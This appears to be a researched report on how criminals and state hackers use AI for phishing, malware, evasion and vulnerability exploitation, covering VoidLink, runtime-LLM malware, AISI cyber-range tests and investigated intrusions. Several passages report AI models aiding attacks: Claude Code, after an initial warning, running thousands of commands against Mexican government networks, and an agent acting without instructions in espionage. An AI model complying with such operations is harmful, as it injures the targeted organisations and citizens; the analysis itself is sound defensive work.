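A major international takedown hit Tycoon2FA in early 2026. According to Microsoft figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive, Tycoon2FA hosted more than three quarters of the phishing sites that make visitors pass a CAPTCHA (a test that they are human) at the end of 2025, but only 41% in March 2026. Yet there were 11.9 million attacks of this type that March, the most in a year. Criminals evidently had little trouble finding fake pages elsewhere, so a tool that only makes more of them solves a fairly minor problem.

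## Does AI help criminals write malware, and can it make malware undetectable?

Malware takes more skill to write than a phishing email, so AI could save criminals more work here. It clearly saves them some, since investigators have found AI-written programs in real break-ins, including one good enough to pass for the work of a professional team. There is much less evidence that AI makes malware undetectable, as sellers also promise.

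### Malware written with AI

The best-documented case is VoidLink, a toolkit for secretly controlling Linux computers, including cloud servers. Someone submitted a copy to VirusTotal in early December 2025, and researchers at the security company Check Point at first thought a well-funded organisation had made it. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) explains why they changed their minds.

The developer had carelessly left a folder open on a server. It contained source code, work plans and files created automatically by TRAE, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent. The TRAE files preserved parts of the developer's original instructions. The plans described 30 weeks of work for three teams, and human teams could have followed them. But the earliest plan dates from 27 November, and a test report from 4 December describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines, which human teams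 could not have written in a week.

Check Point also found that the source code matched the plans' coding rules almost exactly. When its researchers gave the plans to the same tool, it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's. Together with the dates and the TRAE files, these findings leave little doubt that AI wrote most of VoidLink. Either finding alone would not prove much, since careful human programmers also follow rules, and most AI tools will produce similar code from a detailed enough plan.

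It is less clear that VoidLink went from an idea to a working program in under a week, as Check Point suggests. The developer gave the AI some existing code to start from, although Check Point thinks the AI rewrote all of it. Cisco Talos then found victims dating back to September 2025, two months before the project supposedly began. Talos thinks the attackers were using version 1.0 then and that the leaked plans are for version 2.0. If so, the AI spent that week rebuilding a product that already worked. Talos refers to a development time of about two months, and thinks a small team would have struggled to work that fast without AI.

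Most of the victims Talos describes were technology companies, and some were financial services firms. The group that attacked them has probably been active since 2019 and did not seem to use AI in the break-ins themselves. Talos could not rule out that the attacks were authorised security tests. VoidLink records every action and gives its users different levels of permission, which is useful for a company that has to supervise its staff but unusual in criminal software.

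Whoever directed the work on VoidLink knew a lot about both hacking and software development. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) contrasts this developer with most users of criminal forums, who ask a chatbot for malware as if typing into a search engine. VoidLink is therefore good evidence that AI can make an expert much faster, but little evidence of what a beginner could do.

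SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a more ordinary break-in from June 2026, in which an intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the network's users and computers. The security company Huntress recovered the script and concluded that AI had written it. The script still had a placeholder where a server's name should have been, used several backup methods for a simple job and displayed its results in more colours than it needed. Its title ended with "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the intruder had asked the chatbot to fix an earlier, broken version.

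Such clues are weaker than VoidLink's leaked files because people write cluttered code too. The script also did nothing new. Network administrators make the same kind of list for legitimate reasons, and the intruder had broken in before running it.

AI companies often have better evidence because they can see what users ask their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed the Iranian state-backed group MuddyWater using Gemini for research while developing its own malware. MuddyWater had previously relied on public tools, so developing its own malware was an advance, though it is hard to tell how much Gemini contributed. The group also gave Gemini a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's operations.

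According to Check Point, solid evidence of AI-assisted malware before VoidLink mostly involved inexperienced criminals, such as the ransomware group FunkSec, or malware that largely copied open-source programs. At least one ransomware seller also relied on Claude for the programming.

### Ordinary programming help or new kinds of malware?

Much of the code in a criminal operation does ordinary work. Malware has to open files, send data over a network and display results to its operator, as many legitimate programs do. AI can help write this code without improving the parts that do the harm.

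The forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied mostly describe this kind of help. One user had tried ten scripts for downloading emails and listing their subject lines, and none worked properly until ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Forum users who discussed malware generally reported the same improvements any programmer might get from AI. The researchers found no credible account of AI meaningfully improving a payload, the part of malware that does the damage.

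Forum users began adopting Claude for programming on a large scale in January 2026, but Hughes and colleagues found that they still overwhelmingly used it for generic code. Complaints about hard-to-maintain AI projects also became more common. Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers' benefits from AI in late 2025, including in malware development, as productivity gains.

Uncensored chatbots are harder to sell because a mainstream model will usually write generic code without a jailbreak. VoidLink's developer used a commercial programming tool and evidently didn't need a chatbot marketed to criminals, though Check Point thinks the opening instructions may have been partly an attempt to get round the tool's guardrails. Running an uncensored model at home isn't easy either. Forum users put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of hacking tools called it "more of a burden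 than something productive".

The cases that investigators know about may not be typical. Nothing in VoidLink's finished code revealed that AI had written it, and Check Point found out only because of the open folder. Equally skilled but more careful developers could be doing the same thing unnoticed. Check Point therefore advises analysts to assume that AI was involved even when they see no sign of it. That is a sensible warning against treating polished code as proof of a human team, but it is no basis for estimating how much malware AI writes.

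The Russian security company Kaspersky says that language models are generating "substantial portions" of malicious software, according to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026). This is plausible, since legitimate programmers also use AI for much of their code. But even if AI writes much of the code, the malware is not necessarily more dangerous.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

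VoidLink's developer used AI before the attacks, but some newer malware sends requests to a language model from the victim's computer and acts on the answers. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with new AI features, four of which work this way. The fifth, FruitShell, contains text aimed at security products that use AI.

Google had seen two of the four in real attacks. One was PromptSteal, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. It poses as an image generator while sending requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face. The model returns commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, and PromptSteal runs them without checking them. A programmer could easily have written these commands in advance, so the model adds little to what the malware can do. It also makes PromptSteal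 less reliable, because the malware needs a connection to Hugging Face and a correct answer from the model.

Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google was closely watching PromptSteal's use of an open-source model, which Google can't cut off as it can Gemini. But Hugging Face could have cut PromptSteal off, and the malware was probably using stolen access codes that their owners could cancel.

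The other family in real use was QuietVault, which steals software developers' login tokens. It then uses any AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a model.

PromptFlux is closer to what sellers mean by undetectable malware. Its author wanted Gemini to keep rewriting the program so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and one version was supposed to do this every hour. But the author had switched off the self-updating function in the sample Google describes, and the malware showed no ability to break into a computer or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with it.

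PromptLock, the ransomware on Google's list, turned out to be an academic prototype. It shows that a model can write the scripts for a ransomware attack while the attack is under way, but it is not evidence that criminals were doing this.

Assured (2025) was sceptical of the alarm over Google's findings and quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group: "While most of this is experimental, it's a step forward from hypothetical." His description fits both the 2025 samples and the two best-known additions of 2026.

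The HonestCue malware uses Gemini to write the code for the second stage of an infection. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google had not linked HonestCue to any attack campaign and thought that one person or a small group was testing it.

The second, ClosedQuorum, goes further by leaving decisions to AI, whereas malware often receives its orders from a human operator through a control server. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) says that it queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and can continue if one of them is unavailable. Talos found the program through CAIRN, which Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* (2026) describes as a toolkit for finding and classifying malware that uses AI.

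Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, calls the change "effort displacement", meaning that more of an attack can proceed without a person doing the work. This could matter a great deal to a gang that has broken into more computers than its members have time to explore. But Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) says nobody has confirmed that ClosedQuorum has been used in a real attack. It is also unclear how often four chatbots would choose a sensible next step on an unfamiliar network.

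| Malware | Reported | What the model contributes | Known use on victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal | 2025 | Commands for collecting files and system information | Yes, in Ukraine |
| QuietVault | 2025 | A search for more passwords and keys | Yes |
| PromptFlux | 2025 | New versions of the malware's own code | None, unfinished |
| PromptLock | 2025 | Scripts for finding, copying and locking files | None, academic prototype |
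| HonestCue | 2026 | Code for the second stage of an infection | None linked to it |
| ClosedQuorum | 2026 | Choice of the next action | None confirmed |

The largest count suggests that these samples are fairly typical. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), written for Unit 42, which belongs to Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples connected with AI. Only 12 had turned up on computers protected by the company's security product, Cortex XDR. About 97% existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, sealed-off computers where researchers run suspicious files safely. Most were prototypes, security tests or files submitted by researchers.

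McBroom's definition of AI malware included programs that merely pretended to be a well-known AI product, so some of the 12 may not have used AI at all. But the count could also miss a lot, because it covers only one company's customers and can't include AI-written malware that nobody recognised as such. VoidLink would have gone unrecognised without the leak.

By contrast, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that attackers were moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. The two findings are compatible because Google was describing attackers' work as a whole. A gang could use AI every day for research, fraud emails and routine programming without producing a file that belonged in McBroom's collection.

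### How security software recognises malware

The oldest way to detect malware is to look for known patterns. When a security company analyses a new piece of malware, it records a distinctive feature, such as a digital fingerprint of the file or a particular sequence of instructions. It sends this signature to its customers' computers, where security software checks files for a match. Signatures are quick to check and cause few false alarms, but they work only on malware that someone has already analysed, or on close variants of it.

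Security software can also watch what a program does. If a program opens thousands of documents and replaces their contents with scrambled data, it is probably ransomware, whatever its code looks like. Some products first run a suspicious file in a sandbox to see how it behaves. Legitimate programs sometimes do similar things, so a product that is too strict will block a company's backup software.

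A third method is to judge a file by its reputation. The security company may know how many computers have the file, when it first appeared, where it came from and whether a trusted developer has digitally signed it. Even if its code contains nothing suspicious, a program that appeared an hour ago on a single computer will seem less safe than one that has been on millions of computers for years.

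Varying the code defeats only signature-based detection. A new version of a password stealer still has to steal passwords, so security software can still detect it by its behaviour. Its reputation may get worse, because no security company has seen the new file before. The script from the June break-in was also a one-off, and SC Media concludes that defenders need to look for malicious behaviour instead of known code.

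McBroom reaches a similar conclusion from the 405 samples, writing that the AI component "does not evade detection" and that AI changes how people write the code but not how it runs. Palo Alto Networks says it blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, though a company can't count the attacks it failed to notice. The reasoning doesn't depend on the company's success rate, because behavioural detection has the same chance of catching malware that does the same things as before.

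### What does "fully undetectable" mean?

Sellers who call malware fully undetectable usually base this on a clean scan by a set of antivirus products. That is a much lower standard than the name implies. The scan may not include running the program, and it may leave out the more expensive products that large companies use. It also doesn't show what happens when the program reaches a computer where nobody has seen it before.

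New code can often pass such a scan without any special effort. In the Malla study's tests of purchased chatbots, almost all the code that compiled also went undetected. Some of those chatbots were very poor, so the code probably passed more because it was new than because they were skilled at hiding it.

A seller's claim that malware is undetectable can be accurate on the day of sale and soon become false. Suppose a seller has 50 customers, and each sends the same malware to 200 computers, for a total of 10,000 copies. If one computer in 1,000 sends unfamiliar files to a security company for analysis, the company can expect to receive about ten copies. The chance that it receives none is roughly 1 in 22,000. Once the company has written and distributed a signature for the file, its software can block copies sent by any of the 50 customers.

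Now suppose AI gives every customer a different version. Each version reaches only 200 computers, and the company has about an 18% chance of receiving it. The company can expect to see nine of the 50 versions. This benefits the seller, because a signature for one version may not work on the others. But if all 50 behave the same way, a behavioural rule based on any of the nine could also stop the 41 the company hasn't seen.

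The example assumes that the company recognises the file as malicious and that customers install its updates. But some malware goes unnoticed for months, particularly when attackers use it against only a few targets. A criminal who sends malware to thousands of strangers is much less likely to keep it secret.

Besides its varied code, VoidLink has stealth features that respond to the security products it finds on a computer, which could make behavioural detection harder too. This is better evidence that AI can help malware evade detection than anything in the chatbot adverts, though skilled developers built such features before they had AI. VoidLink did not stay undetectable, as Talos has published rules for recognising its network traffic and a signature for ClamAV, a free antivirus program.

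### An AI label on an old trade

Crypter sellers have always had to update their products when antivirus companies learn to recognise the output, and customers come back for the new version. Programs that change the appearance of each copy of a virus have existed since the early 1990s, long before language models could write them.

A recent example is the Metamorphic Crypter, whose seller on the Exploit forum says that Windows Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, and most other antivirus products cannot detect it at all. Each order supposedly produces a unique version of the customer's malware, with AI helping to vary the code.

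Trellix monitored the sales thread for five weeks and saw software updates, a public review, a dispute over customer support and a discussion of new services. The seller reportedly turns away malware that the crypter can't handle. All this suggests a real business that cares about repeat customers, though the refusals also suggest that the guarantee has limits.

Trellix does not report buying the crypter or testing its output, so it confirmed neither that the files were undetectable nor that the seller used AI. An ordinary program can also produce endless variations by making random changes, and a customer who received two different files could not tell whether AI had made them. Trellix acknowledges that unique versions are nothing new, but it calls the addition of AI a "meaningful advancement" in automating evasion, a conclusion that the advert alone can't support.

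AI could still help the seller work faster, as it does other programmers. If it cuts the time needed to update the crypter from two days to two hours, customers will spend less time with malware that antivirus software can recognise, even if no single version stays undetected any longer.

The evidence for PolyEngine, a packer, is even weaker. A packer wraps a program in a different form and can serve much the same purpose as a crypter. In April 2026 the administrator of a criminal forum posted a description of PolyEngine and claimed to have used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to improve the code and make it better at avoiding detection. Sophos noticed that the wording was almost identical to a post on X from the day before, which linked to a public copy of the project. The administrator may have written both posts or copied someone else's work. Sophos did not validate the claims,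 but noted that the administrator's position made them more credible to other members.

Sophos saw the same kind of marketing in an advert for a new version of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals have used for years. The seller promoted its ability to connect to Claude. Sophos thought the connection mainly offered convenience and automation, and that sellers were using AI to make established tools stand out.

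Hughes and colleagues found heated forum discussions about whether AI could make remote-access tools harder to detect, but no credible account of anyone managing it. In one thread, a user explained how to disguise a known crypter with help from DeepSeek. Another replied that threat analysts would have little to do if this was how people were developing the next generation of malware.

The absence of success stories isn't conclusive. Anyone with a working method has reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would help antivirus companies and rivals. The study covers forums that anyone can join, and better-organised groups may talk elsewhere. But malware sellers want customers to know that their products work, and Hughes and colleagues argue that real gains would have produced a visible trade in tools or services. They found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model, only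 some fairly trivial products that sellers said AI had helped write.

They did find good evidence that AI helps other criminals avoid detection. People who run fake social media accounts, romance scams and spam websites use it to vary their text and make automated activity look human. Variation is much more useful there than in malware because platforms often find such accounts by looking for repeated wording and regular habits. The forum users who did this well still put in a lot of manual work.

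## Can these tools find and exploit software vulnerabilities?

The best AI models of late 2026 can find unknown flaws in heavily tested software and write working exploits. No seller of a criminal chatbot has shown that their product can do the same. The adverts obscure this because "finds vulnerabilities" can mean scanning for known flaws, writing an exploit for a published flaw, or discovering an unreported one, and these tasks differ enormously in difficulty.

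### Scanning, exploit-writing and discovery

Most flaws that researchers report get a number in a public catalogue, along with a list of the affected versions. A scanner works out what software a computer is running and checks it against these lists. OpenVAS, a free scanner that companies use on their own networks, did this long before anyone sold a criminal chatbot.

A beginner may struggle more with the scanner's report, which can list hundreds of possible problems, including false alarms. Here too, free AI tools can help. Sophos found a forum member recommending one, Metatron, a legitimate assistant for penetration testers that runs a model on the user's own computer. It interprets scan results and suggests exploits and fixes.

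Writing an exploit for a published flaw takes more skill, because the programmer has to turn a description into code that works reliably. If someone has already published working code, the job may be little more than copying and adapting it. The exploit works only on computers without the fix, but many computers often lack it.

Finding a new flaw is usually the hardest of these jobs and the most valuable to an attacker, because even a victim who installs every update on time is vulnerable to it. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it.

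### The exploit credited to APEX AI

APEX AI's WinRAR exploit is still the only public sample from a criminal product. Sophos dates the product's announcement to 12 April 2026, about nine months after researchers discovered the WinRAR flaw. At most, the exploit shows that the AI can write code for a published flaw.

The sample is weak evidence even that APEX AI can write exploits. Trellix says only that APEX AI "reportedly" generated the exploit, and does not describe testing it on a vulnerable copy of WinRAR. The seller could have written the exploit himself or adapted someone else's. According to Sophos, he is known mainly for building websites, control panels and programs that intercept data, so he can evidently code. His advert also promises occasional free software to demonstrate what APEX AI can do, so the exploit serves as advertising.

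A seller who had found a real vulnerability would have good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would alert the software's maker. But the seller could still offer better evidence than this by taking a newly published flaw that had no known exploit and releasing a working one, with a record of how the AI wrote it.

Criminal chatbots have also done poorly in independent tests. In the Malla study, none of the 50 attempted exploits for a call-centre program worked. Xanthorox had no information on fairly recent vulnerabilities. But those products ran on old models, and the best models have improved a great deal since.

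### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but started Project Glasswing to let about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use it to repair their software before criminals had anything similar.

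Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

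Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. For these it published figures on how often the model was right:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

About 91% of the flaws people checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model estimated. If the unchecked ones are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. These figures are more informative than the partners' total of 10,000 because outside security firms did most of the checking.

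One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a security component used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the visitor's browser. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own tests on many of these models. Some are self-contained puzzles in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Others are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that take many steps to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

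Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that runs from exploring a network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, but Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version did so within weeks.

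AISI had planted weaknesses in both of those ranges. It then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, using routes AISI had not planted, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the true rate is probably higher.

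| Model | Range | Complete attacks | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

An error in setting up Zero Energy gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and nobody was defending the network. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same help from it. The result shows what the model can do if those safeguards fail or someone removes them.

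Other results from the autumn are closer to pure vulnerability discovery and exploit-writing. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), an Anthropic model built five working exploit chains in laboratory tests against targets including Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux. An exploit chain combines several flaws because one flaw seldom gets through all the layers of protection in modern software.

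The other result came from a public model. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW took six days to build an exploit that chained three Chrome flaws to run XBOW's own code on a Windows computer. According to the article, the exploit is worth $250,000. XBOW's researchers are specialists, so this is another case of AI making experts faster. Google has fixed all three flaws.

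### Why criminals don't simply use the best models

Companies restrict their strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview in June, and each had to meet its requirements. The same month, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Anthropic also monitors Mythos users' requests and blocks dangerous ones.

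Stolen accounts could bypass some of these restrictions. Trellix writes that criminals on one forum were reselling access to Claude Mythos, but the caption on its screenshot of the offers names a different model, Claude Fable 5. Trellix doesn't report testing any of the accounts.

Open-weight models are the more lasting problem because no company can withdraw them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the leading open-weight model at the time. It performed about as well on 70 puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

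AISI also measures the length of security tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, as of February 2026, this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long.

In December, AISI tested the next leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a restricted model from June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months later, in November. Kimi refused no tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or alter it.

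*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. There were too few attempts to rank the two models, since a model that succeeds half the time would still succeed three times or fewer in about one of every six sets of ten attempts. Neither model could break into another target, Zero Energy. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42.

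Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to hackers by removing hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi might have scored higher otherwise, but the removal didn't stop it from hacking. Much of the skill involved in hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot says Kimi rivals the top American models at programming, and a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the product.

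If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model should be able to solve Zero Energy by about July 2027. Martin also cites a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that open-weight models will probably match today's closed ones in 2027.

As that happens, a seller who rebrands a good open-weight model will be able to say truthfully that it can find vulnerabilities. But his customers will be able to get the same model for free. He could still charge for running it, since a large model needs expensive computers, though he would be competing with legitimate hosting companies that do this cheaply. He would also need to supply an AI agent that can run tools and test its own ideas for hours, which is how the models attacked AISI's ranges. With a chatbot that only answers questions, the customer would have to do most of that work.

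### Have criminals used unknown flaws found by AI?

In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of a criminal group using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) adds that AI helped to discover the flaw as well as exploit it. Google did not identify the model but did not think it was Gemini.

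The criminals planned to attack many targets at once, but their own mistakes probably interfered. Google reported the flaw to the tool's developers, who fixed it. The case shows that criminals can use AI to find and exploit a flaw, but there is no evidence that they profited from it. The headline of The Independent's *Hackers use AI to create worst security flaw for first time* (2026) is slightly wrong, because the programmers, not the hackers, created the flaw.

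Amazon's investigators discovered that, in a case from November, AI agents had found an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for medical images, and used it to take full control of a university's server. The attackers ran the agents with Cairn, a free penetration-testing program that is separate from the Talos toolkit of the same name. *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agents did this without human guidance. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they succeeded only after a day of failed attempts.

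The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports the clearest known example of AI discovering a flaw during a real attack. It describes the attackers as suspected China-linked hackers, so they may not have been ordinary criminals. It also says the developers had not yet released a fixed version, so other users of the software were still at risk.

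The evidence is less certain for attacks on MiCollab, Mitel's business communications product. Hackers stole data through flaws that Mitel had not yet announced, apparently for extortion. *Mitel MiCollab Zero-Days Exploited in Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the consultancy Accenture thought AI had probably helped. Even if Accenture is right, the AI may have helped with something other than finding or exploiting the flaws.

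Attackers also use AI to exploit published flaws. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) covers a Google report from November about a system that attacked real targets this way without human involvement. The software's makers had already fixed those flaws, so the system relied on victims being slow to update.

None of these investigators has linked the attacks to a branded criminal chatbot, although the model in Google's May case remains unknown.

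### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders had the strongest models first and have used them heavily. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Attackers can't use a fixed flaw against an up-to-date computer. At the start of November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

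Finding flaws is much faster than fixing them, however. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws rated high or critical to open-source developers, who had fixed 75. It was early in the 90 days that developers normally get to fix a flaw, and Anthropic had probably missed some fixes. But the average serious flaw took two weeks to fix, and some developers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

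AI can also speed up repairs. Companies using a public Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, partly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

A fix protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it alerts attackers to the flaw. If a company installs updates 14 days after release and attackers need ten days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for four days. If AI cuts those ten days to one, the company is exposed for 13 days and would have to install updates by the fifth day to be as safe as before. The thousands of flaws that defenders find with AI therefore give attackers more to exploit wherever people update slowly.

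Companies can't always install updates immediately, because updates sometimes break things. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That update changed how the software detected threats and did not fix a vulnerability, but a rushed patch can fail in the same way. A hospital that tests each update first is exposed for longer, but skipping the tests might disable its systems. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC nevertheless advised organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet.

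Attackers don't have to be so careful, since a failed exploit usually does them little harm. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI would favour attackers for now because defenders can't use it as freely. He thought attacks would probably increase while automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

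By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using free hacking programs with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to mainstream ones. Their AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but used ordinary hacking tools and were fairly easy to detect. The NCSC thought basic security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

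## Which AI tools turn up in investigated attacks?

Attackers in the best-documented cases mostly used mainstream models, especially Claude. Many worked through the programming agent Claude Code. A few used open-weight or uncensored models. No investigator in these cases named a branded criminal chatbot as the tool, though some would have had little chance of noticing one.

### Data theft and ransomware in 2025

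Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude looked for vulnerable networks, helped the criminal break into them, and copied and sorted the files. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

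The criminal set the goal and gave Claude a file of preferred methods, but Anthropic says Claude made many of the decisions, including which data to take. Anthropic banned the accounts. Its report does not say whether any victim paid.

The number of victims is less certain than the press coverage suggested. Anthropic wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, but The Japan Times (2025) left out "potentially". The ransom notes in Anthropic's report are simulated examples, so outsiders can't compare them with what the victims received.

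The same report covers a ransomware seller in the UK who had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a full kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a crypter advertised as fully undetectable. The business was much the same as that of the chatbot sellers, except that this seller used AI to make the products instead of selling access to AI.

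Anthropic says the seller seemed unable to program the encryption or fix faults without Claude. The seller decided what to build, kept asking for improvements and looked for customers. Anthropic banned the account. It calls the ransomware capable but identifies no buyers or victims in its report, so the case shows that AI-written ransomware was offered for sale, but not that it harmed anyone.

### The attack on Mexican government networks

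Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government networks and steal data. The Israeli company Gambit Security investigated the attack. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker got into at least nine public organisations, took over hundreds of internal systems and copied 150 gigabytes of data.

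The 195 million in the headline is the number of citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total must include several records for some people or records of people who have died.

The attacker used Claude Code to help with the break-ins, sending it more than 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. A news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* adds that Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on the government's networks.

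The attacker also did some of the hacking by hand. Gambit found that AI greatly shortened the time between getting into a network and controlling it, but nobody can observe how long the same person would have taken without AI.

Security Affairs gives Gambit's count from earlier in the investigation, which was ten government agencies and a financial institution. The figure of nine agencies comes from Gambit's full report, which VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates to 10 April.

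Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, but the case had already brought Claude favorable attention among criminals. Sophos found that the administrator of a criminal forum had posted about the attack, prompting members to discuss it and exchange stolen Claude code.

### Spies and organised criminals in 2026

The largest operations on record also relied on mainstream models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe an espionage campaign that their employer, Anthropic, disrupted in November 2025. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude Code explored the networks, exploited a flaw, collected login details and used them to gain further access, often without waiting for instructions. The attackers chose the overall direction and controlled the final download of the data.

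Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers later cases. In one, a group's activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took emails from at least eight. It also stole the design of a drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

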